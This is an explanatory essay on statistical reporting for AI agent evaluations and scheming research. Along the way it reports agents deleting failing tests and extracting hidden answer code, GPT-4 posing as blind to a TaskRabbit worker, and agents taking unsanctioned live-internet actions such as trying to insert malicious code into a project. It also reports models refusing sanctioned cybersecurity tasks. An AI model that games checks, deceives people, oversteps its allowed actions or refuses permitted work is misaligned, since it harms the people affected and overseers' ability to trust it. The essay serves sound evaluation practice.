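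An evaluator who uses such a tool can calculate its survival rate, the share of proposed slices that pass on held-out episodes. If nine of 30 slices pass, the rate is 30%. She can also run the tool on two random halves of one agent's episodes, where every difference it proposes is due to chance. If it proposes 25 slices for the two halves and 30 for two different agents, the number of slices is almost no evidence of how much the agents differ.

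## How should the comparisons examined, and the null results, be reported?

If nine of 30 proposed slices pass on held-out episodes and the evaluator's report describes only those nine, readers cannot tell that the other 21 existed or correct for them. She can prevent this by keeping a record of everything she examines and publishing it with the report.

### A ledger of analyses

The ledger has one row for every comparison, whether or not it looks interesting. Each row gives the finding's status, the episodes she used, the estimate, its interval, and whether the result appears in the main text. A plain prevalence also gets a row, because she could have chosen to leave it out.

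Suppose she has split her coding evaluation, with 200 episodes from 20 tasks for discovery and 200 from the other 20 tasks held back. She finds claimed tests in 30 of the discovery episodes and 20 of the held-back ones. She also notices four discovery episodes in which the agent deletes a failing test. Part of her ledger looks like this:

| What she examined | Status | Episodes | Estimate | 95% interval | Main text? |
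|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, against the predecessor's 3% | Pre-specified | All 400 | 5% | 2.5% to 9.9% | Yes |
| Claimed tests, first count | Discovered only | 200 discovery | 15% | None | No |
| Claimed tests, frozen codebook | Discovered, then confirmed | 200 held back | 10% | 4% to 22% | Yes |
| Deleted tests, first count | Discovered only | 200 discovery | 2% | None | Yes |
| Deleted tests, frozen codebook | Discovered only; the check found no cases | 200 held back | 0% | Up to about 7% | Yes |
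| Refusals, Python against JavaScript | Discovered only | All 400 | 7% against 3% | None | No |
| Claimed tests, long against short episodes | Discovered only | 200 discovery | 16% against 14% | None | No |

The intervals account for the similarity between attempts at the same task, with a correlation of 0.2 for refusals and 0.4 for the other behaviours. Four rows have no interval because she decided what to count after seeing the data. The drop in claimed tests from 15% to 10% would be expected if the first count was inflated, but the margins are wide enough that it could also be chance.

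She needs a rule for the last column, because she could otherwise keep a complete ledger and still move every disappointing result to an appendix. A sensible rule is to include the pre-specified result and everything she tested on held-out episodes in the main text, whatever the results.

She also spent about three hours filtering the discovery transcripts on a dashboard before she started the ledger. She cannot reconstruct what she looked at, but at one to three minutes per view, she would have seen about 60 to 180 views. Her report could say: "We logged 38 comparisons. We specified one in advance and tested two on held-out episodes, and the other 35 are exploratory. Before we began logging, one of us also browsed the discovery transcripts for about three hours, which we estimate involved 60 to 180 further comparisons."

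The estimate is rough but still useful. If each view amounted to an independent comparison at the 5% level and there were no real differences, she should have expected three to nine false positives from browsing alone. A reader who knows this will treat the gap between Python and JavaScript as a lead to check.

The dashboard could add a row to the ledger every time someone applies a filter, which would save her the work. But an automatic ledger may run to thousands of rows, and a developer could hide a worrying result among them. Sorting the rows by status and effect size makes such a result easier to find.

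She should publish the ledger with the report rather than offer it on request. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning, cites a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. For 1,669 of the papers (93%), the authors did not share the data when asked.

### "Not found" and "absent"

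The refusal result is null, since its p-value of about 0.1 is above the planned threshold of 0.05. It doesn't rule out that the new agent refuses more often than its predecessor, because the interval for the new rate runs from slightly below the old rate of 3% to more than three times that rate.

The evaluator should therefore report the estimate, the interval, and the smallest rise that her design could reliably have detected. Her 400 episodes carry about as much information as 143 independent ones, so her test has an 80% chance of a significant result only if the true refusal rate reaches about 7% to 8%, more than double the old rate. She would probably have missed a rise from 3% to 5%.

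A researcher should calculate a test's power from the sample size and a range of possible true rates. Some researchers instead calculate the power to detect exactly the difference they observed, but that only restates the p-value, so it always looks low after a null result.

To claim that refusals have not risen by enough to matter, she has to decide beforehand how large a rise would matter. Suppose a rise of less than two percentage points would make no difference to anyone using the agent. Her whole interval would then have to lie below 5% to support the claim, but it extends to 9.9%.

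The deleted tests need a different calculation, because the usual formula for a margin of error gives zero when there are no cases. She can take the equation that gave the number of episodes to read for discovery and solve it instead for p, the highest rate that would still produce no cases in n independent episodes at least 5% of the time:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

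By the rule of three, a count of zero in 200 independent episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

Her held-back episodes are not independent, though. With a correlation of 0.4, they carry as much information as about 43 independent ones, so the limit is about 3/43, or 7%. The correlation is a guess, because episodes without any cases give no information about how cases cluster. If the behaviour depended entirely on the task, she would effectively have only 20 observations, and the limit would be about 14% by the exact formula, which is better than the approximation at rates this high. Reporting both limits makes sense if the four discovery cases all came from one task.

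A judge that misses cases raises the limit further. If it catches 80% of them, the limit after 200 independent episodes without a flag is about 3/(200 × 0.8), or 1.9%.

She could write, "We found no deleted tests in 200 held-out episodes on 20 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The agent did delete a failing test in four of the 200 discovery episodes." Without the second sentence, readers might conclude that the agent never deletes failing tests, which is false.

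### A null result and a post-hoc estimate in one trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial's results are easy to misquote in either direction. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together used harmless materials to imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

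The pre-registered primary outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62, p = 0.759). A report can therefore say that the trial found no evidence that language models raised the completion rate, but not that language models do not help, because the interval includes both a large reduction in the rate and more than a doubling.

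Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1. So few people finished in either group that the interval includes even this ratio. They also report that, given the success rate in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A tripling of the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

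They then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated that people with language models are 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right. Both upper limits are 2.62 by coincidence.) They estimated an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

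Hong and colleagues label this analysis post hoc. It suggests that language models may help modestly with single tasks, which would be worth testing in a new trial. But a report that "AI makes novices 40% more successful" would leave out that the figure is post hoc and uncertain, and would misstate what it measures. The figure is an estimate for a hypothetical new task, extrapolated from five tasks. For completing the three core tasks, the same statistical model gives an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

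In their discussion, they also treat the upper limit as a finding and describe effects above about 2.6 times as excluded. That is reasonable given the model, and the three alternative models they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates. But they chose the model after seeing the data, so this limit is weaker evidence than one from a planned analysis.

In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Both analyses were pre-specified, but the first, which included everyone, was the main one. The second would not pass a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks, though Hong and colleagues had decided against a correction because each task tests a separate skill. They write in the discussion that access to language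 models "did improve" performance on this task, a stronger claim than the main result supports.

### When the scoring rule decides the answer

Sometimes a single scoring choice greatly changes the result from the same set of episodes. This happened when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

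GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR reported three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
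| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with its earlier results. It also published the other two estimates and wrote that it considers none of them a robust measurement. Publishing them was useful because the interval around 11.3 hours, which runs from 5 to 40 hours, excludes both. That interval leaves them out because it covers only the uncertainty that remains once the scoring rule is chosen.

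The three figures also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules. Counting it as success comes closer to measuring whether the model could get a passing score by any means. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that figure's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

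METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, and told readers that it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but readers of any list of comparisons would want to know whether someone else could remove an entry.

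A specification curve extends this approach to many choices at once. The researcher lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs the analysis with every combination, and plots the results from smallest to largest, with marks underneath showing which options produced each result. Vaccaro's 2,430 tests of anchoring could be plotted this way.

For refusals, the evaluator might vary three choices. She can count the 14 partial refusals or leave them out. She can keep each persistent refusal or rerun it once, in which case half of the 20 disappear. And she can keep or drop 16 episodes that ran out of tokens, none of which contained a refusal. In order of size, the eight results are:

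| Refusal rate | Partial refusals | Persistent refusals | Out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Left out | Rerun | Kept |
| 2.6% | Left out | Rerun | Dropped |
| 5.0% | Left out | Kept | Kept |
| 5.2% | Left out | Kept | Dropped |
| 6.0% | Counted | Rerun | Kept |
| 6.3% | Counted | Rerun | Dropped |
| 8.5% | Counted | Kept | Kept |
| 8.9% | Counted | Kept | Dropped |

The treatment of partial refusals and reruns changes the result a lot, while the token rule barely changes it. The third row is the analysis she registered, so it stays the main result. The other rows show how much that result depends on her choices.

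Six of the eight rates in the table are above the predecessor's 3%, but that majority shouldn't decide the comparison, because all eight rates come from the same episodes and she could change the tally by adding another choice. The rates with reruns also measure something different, so she would have to recalculate the predecessor's rate with reruns to compare the agents fairly on that measure.

### A promise about nulls and a log of deviations

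A researcher can commit to reporting null results before knowing whether there will be any. Otterson (2026) did this in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, a study of models that write software tests. One model writes a set of tests, and a program inserts small defects into the code to check which ones the tests miss. A second model, the critic, then writes tests to catch the missed defects. Otterson wanted to know whether a critic from another company (OpenAI) would catch more defects than one from the first model's company (Anthropic).

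The protocol required null results to be reported as prominently as positive ones. It also required each result to be presented for all the code modules pooled, for the pool without one extreme module, and for each module separately, so that the researcher could not drop the least flattering version.

The pipeline with the OpenAI critic caught five defects that the other pipeline missed, and the other caught none that it missed, a null result with a p-value of 0.0625. Otterson reports the null in the abstract, next to the study's positive result, as "no effect detectable at this design's power". The wording is apt because the smallest two-sided p-value possible with five disagreements is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so the result could not have been significant even with all five favoring the OpenAI critic.

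An earlier analysis had found an advantage for the OpenAI critic, with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Nearly all of that advantage came from a software error that cut off the Anthropic model's replies at 16,000 tokens without warning and gave the truncated tests no credit. The OpenAI model wrote shorter replies and never reached a limit. A review of the finished analysis caught the problem, but Otterson points out that publishing the false result would have broken none of the study's preregistered rules.

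The correction required reruns, which could easily have become a way to search for a better answer. Otterson recorded each change in an append-only log, which contains ten numbered amendments to the protocol and one to the prompts. When one combination of module and critic kept crashing, he wrote in the log before the fifth attempt that it would be the last. That attempt failed too, and he reported the result as missing. He also disclosed that he had spent more on runs he threw away than on those he counted.

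A second experiment shows why the null result did not mean there was no effect. Otterson gave both critics the same starting tests and repeated the comparison five times on each of four modules. This time the OpenAI critic caught 17.8 percentage points more of the remaining defects (95% interval 3.9 to 34.7). He treats this as a pilot result, and one of the 20 repetitions, in which a reply was again cut off, accounts for 59% of the extra defects caught. The study is also limited because Otterson wrote two of the four modules himself and, as he discloses, an AI assistant drafted the paper from his records.

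Our evaluator could keep a simpler log that records the date of each change, the reason for it, whether anyone had seen results by then, and the estimate with and without the change. For example, the test machine might fail halfway through four episodes, which her plan doesn't cover. She could keep the episodes and note that dropping them would leave the refusal rate at about 5%.

The most informative entry is whether anyone had seen results. Hong and colleagues changed their statistical test and lowered the threshold for success in one task after the trial had started, but before they learned which participants had used language models, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour one group.

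### What two reporting checklists ask for

Medicine has the most developed rules for separating planned from unplanned analyses. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should include. The 32-item REFORMS checklist covers research that uses a machine learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, a description that fits many AI evaluations reasonably well.

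| What a reader needs to know | CONSORT, by Hopewell and colleagues | REFORMS, by Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which analyses came before the data | Pre-specified outcomes; a label on every additional analysis as pre-specified or post hoc | No such label |
| What changed after the start | Important changes, including unplanned outcomes and analyses, with reasons | No item |
| How uncertain the results are | Effect size and precision for each primary and secondary outcome | Uncertainty estimates and how the researchers calculated them |
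| What else the researchers tried | Any other analyses performed | All models trained, all metrics used to compare them, and how the researchers chose which models to report |
| How many comparisons they made | Multiplicity as a limitation, "if relevant" | No item |

Kapoor and colleagues do not intend their checklist to replace preregistration, which explains some of its gaps. It is also stricter than CONSORT in covering the models and metrics that researchers tried and set aside, which suits AI evaluation. But that item refers to models the researchers trained, so an evaluator testing a company's finished model would have to extend it to every prompt, judge and agent setting she tried.

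Neither checklist includes the total number of comparisons or an estimate of unlogged browsing. CONSORT covers "any other analyses performed", but an evaluator might not think of filtering a dashboard as an analysis. Its item on sample size covers the assumptions used in planning, not the smallest effect the finished study could have detected. It requires a result for every planned outcome but has no item on how prominently to report each one, so reporting a null result only in the last row of a table can satisfy the checklist.

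Checklists seem to improve reporting, though the evidence is not from experiments. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items than journals that did not. They caution that this does not prove endorsement caused the difference, and endorsing journals may attract more careful researchers. In machine learning, Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with code and data. The next year the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%.

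## When is a discovered finding enough without confirmation?

Whether a discovered finding needs confirmation depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Her ledger lists four discovery episodes in which the agent deleted a failing test, and none among the 200 episodes she held back. If the agent's tool calls really removed those tests, the four episodes are enough to show that the agent can do this, however rarely. She doesn't have a trustworthy rate, so a claim about how often the agent does it would need confirmation.

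### Three kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "The agent can delete a failing test" | One complete, authentic transcript and a description of the conditions |
| Rate | "The agent deletes a failing test in 2% of episodes" | A stated population, the number of episodes examined, a fixed counting rule and usually new episodes |
| Comparison | "The agent deletes more tests than its predecessor" | The same for both agents, under the same conditions |

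An evaluator who searches for examples of a behavior can still show that it occurred, even though the selected examples can't show how often. If the evaluator searches 10,000 transcripts and finds only one in which the agent deleted a test, the agent still deleted it. One case is also enough to refute a universal claim, such as a developer's assurance that its agent never deletes tests.

An evaluator still has to describe the case correctly. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 said that the model had tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots), and had posed as a blind person. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing, because the model could not browse. OpenAI has not published the prompts or the transcript, so outsiders can't tell how much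 the researcher encouraged the lie. The episode may show that the model could deceive someone when a person set up the opportunity, which is less than many people concluded from it.

A single case can also be an accident. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a tennis player calling a good serve out. She may be cheating or may have misjudged one ball, and we can only find out by looking at her other calls. If the agent deleted a test while clearing out temporary files, it has no tendency to delete tests that fail. Ten more attempts at the same task would be easy to run and would help show whether the deletion was an accident or part of a pattern.

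### What ape-language research got wrong

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute define scheming as AI systems "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". They compare research on it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers, like others in the field, wrote down the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance.

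The psychologist Herb Terrace was initially hopeful about his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded and counted every interaction. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Funders abandoned the field after Terrace published his findings.

Summerfield and colleagues find four faults in the scheming literature: it relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has weak theory, and describes models as having beliefs and intentions that the experiments haven't established. They add that not every paper has all four.

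Missing controls matter most for rates and comparisons. In one study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did, but a model that simply follows instructions would be expected to do the same. In another study, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, some of which may simply have been poor moves.

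Some experiments give a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. One suggested control is to tell the model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers just as much over dessert, its wavering over the shutdown is poor evidence that it wants to survive.

### Replies to the critique

One reply is that some of this research claimed only to show that a behaviour can occur. A study in which a model hid insider trading from its manager was presented as an "existence proof" focused on a single example. Even a rare behaviour can matter a great deal for safety, because one that appears in one episode in 10,000 will appear about 100 times a day in a system that runs a million episodes a day. Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes are useful for pointing out risks and worst cases, but they object that other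 people then cite them as firmer evidence than they are, even when the original paper includes a caveat.

Others will say that warnings have to come early. Summerfield and colleagues concede that their analogy with chimpanzee research does not hold on this point, because chimpanzees were not getting more capable every few months. They accept that researchers may sometimes be right to publish before running every control, but think the field has favoured speed too much.

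They also reject the argument that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should count almost any data as evidence of it. They think this invites groupthink and confirmation bias. They are right that high stakes shouldn't lower the standard of evidence, but high stakes can still justify acting on weak evidence, as long as nobody describes it as strong.

The field has also changed. In 2025, Summerfield and colleagues already noted that more papers were using controls and that some researchers had preregistered parts of their analysis. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) calls for work on which causes produce scheming and whether larger-scale training will strengthen or weaken them. In July 2026 Apollo, which tests models for deception, reported its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol as a comparison. According to its *Scheming research* page, Apollo found no evidence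 of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the baselines it tested. The Apollo examples show better practice at one organisation, but not how common controls have become elsewhere.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) respond to the complaint about contrived scenarios by studying real use. They collected more than 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X, as screenshots or shared links, and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, including cases in which agents ignored direct instructions, got around safeguards or lied to users. Their stated aims include proving that behaviours known from experiments also occur in real use, and finding hypotheses for future experiments. Discovered findings suit both aims, provided that the transcripts are genuine. Shared links are stronger evidence than screenshots, which people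 can fake.

Dividing the 698 incidents by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this doesn't measure how often users encounter scheming, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched for words related to scheming and people post strange conversations more readily than dull ones. The incidents also include "scheming-related" behaviour, such as disobedience without concealment.

The researchers report that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. So growing interest in the topic probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Wider use of agents might explain the rest, because twice as many episodes would produce twice as many incidents even if agents schemed at the same rate. To show that agents had become more likely to scheme, the researchers would need to know how many episodes people ran each month.

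### Faults in the evaluation itself

Some discovered findings need no new episodes to confirm them because they describe only the episodes already collected. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Its staff noticed refusals in a sample of failed attempts, then searched the full set. One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It mostly repeated that it could not comply, often through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

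Nobody had planned to measure refusals, but the institute had all 710 attempts, and the model refused in 30% of them. That figure would need confirmation only as an estimate of how often the model refuses elsewhere. It was enough for interpreting the scores, and the institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

How much the refusals lowered the score depends on how they were spread across tasks, because the institute reported the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model solves any task 20% of the time when it tries. If it makes ten real attempts at every task, its expected score is 89%. If it refuses three of the ten attempts at every task, its expected score is still 79%. But if it refuses all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks and none at the others, its expected score drops to about 62%.

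Several other models gave up partway. They stopped calling tools and wrote long farewells or requests for help, one of which began "My dearest friend". On ten tasks that no model solved, a judge found that three models said the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20% to 60% of their messages. The institute had not validated the judge, so these percentages are rough. The institute also suggested that different prompts might keep the models working, but that is a comparison claim, and testing it requires new runs.

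Transcripts can also expose faults in a benchmark. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built judges for four kinds of flaw and froze them. They then ran the judges on held-out transcripts and had people check a sample of the results. They verified problems in five widely used benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, one task was to run three scripts and report the labels on the final plot. The agent found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the scripts.

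That transcript is enough reason to repair the task, because the answer is in the same file for every agent. How much such leaks have raised the benchmark's scores is a separate question, which depends on how often they occur.

A judge's flag is weaker evidence than a transcript that a person has checked. Mohl and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that only about 39% of GPT-5.4's flags for leaked answers and about 17% of its flags for broken tools were correct. The judges flagged nearly every transcript from one security benchmark, probably because its tasks require agents to look for hidden information. A person therefore has to confirm the flaw in the transcript, even when the finding doesn't need to be confirmed on new episodes.

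Ruling out a flaw takes more work than finding one. Mohl and colleagues calculate that if reviewers catch 80% of violations, they would have to read about 75 transcripts without finding any to rule out a violation rate of 5% or more. This follows from the rule of three, since 3/(75 × 0.8) = 5%. Estimating the rate with reasonable precision takes about 200 transcripts.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

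The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a discovered finding with far higher stakes. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The most serious case was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, which a human maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

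The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* gives the total as 19 actions across 122 runs. CPO Magazine's *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests* puts it at about one run in 12. Both are correct, and other choices of unit give other figures:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions per 100 runs | 16 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 (8%) |
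| The same, for Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| The same, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| The same, for the other five models | 0 of 44 |

The institute warns that the 19 cases arose mainly from one agent's sustained activity and were not separate incidents. Several of the actions came from the same run, so it would be wrong to say that agents misbehaved in 16% of runs.

The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a good hypothesis for a new test with isolated runs. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it treats the runs as independent. They were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. A reader would also pick out this comparison after seeing the table.

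These figures do not estimate how often agents do this in ordinary use. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access, in configurations that the public cannot buy. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is under other conditions. Another thousand runs of the same test would narrow the interval for these conditions but would not show how likely the behaviour is under others.

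The existence claim is much firmer, because GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, which answers part of the objection about contrived scenarios, although a nearly impossible task is also a form of pressure. The institute has been searching its old evaluations for earlier cases and has scanned around 40,000 transcripts so far, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026).

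### Acting before confirmation

The institute ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the first alert, before counting anything. Stopping left some tests unfinished, but waiting to measure a reliable rate could have harmed strangers.

The same reasoning works for less urgent cases. Let p be the probability that a pattern is real and common enough to matter. Let L be the net loss from waiting for confirmation if it is, and C the net loss from acting if it is not. Acting first is better when

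p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

Suppose a company wants to start using the coding agent on Monday. The evaluator has seen the four deleted tests but has not opened the held-back episodes, and her coders need five days to label them. She puts the chance of a serious problem at 30%. If there is one, she expects five days of use to cause $20,000 of damage. The company could have a person approve every deletion of a test, or it could postpone the release. Either would prevent the damage:

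| Action for five days | Cost, and so C | L ($20,000 minus the cost) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each deletion | $1,000 | $19,000 | 5% |
| Postpone the release | $15,000 | $5,000 | 75% |

The company should therefore require approvals and release on time. The evaluator doesn't have to defend her 30%, because any value between 5% and 75% leads to the same decision.

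After finding no deleted tests in the held-back episodes, she might lower p to 10%. That is still above 5%, so the company should keep the approvals while she runs the agent on more tasks, if another week of them has the same downsides and benefits as before. A public claim that this agent deletes more tests than a competitor's should wait, because C is then large and a week's delay does almost no harm.

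The rule is only as reliable as the guesses that go into it. People tend to overrate patterns they discovered themselves, so a colleague should estimate p as well. With a high enough L, any anecdote will justify any precaution. If a catastrophe would be a million times as bad as taking the precaution, the rule justifies the precaution once the catastrophe's probability reaches about one in a million, and nobody can estimate such a probability from a few transcripts. In that situation it makes sense to prefer precautions that take few resources and are easy to reverse, and to set a date for reviewing them against new episodes.
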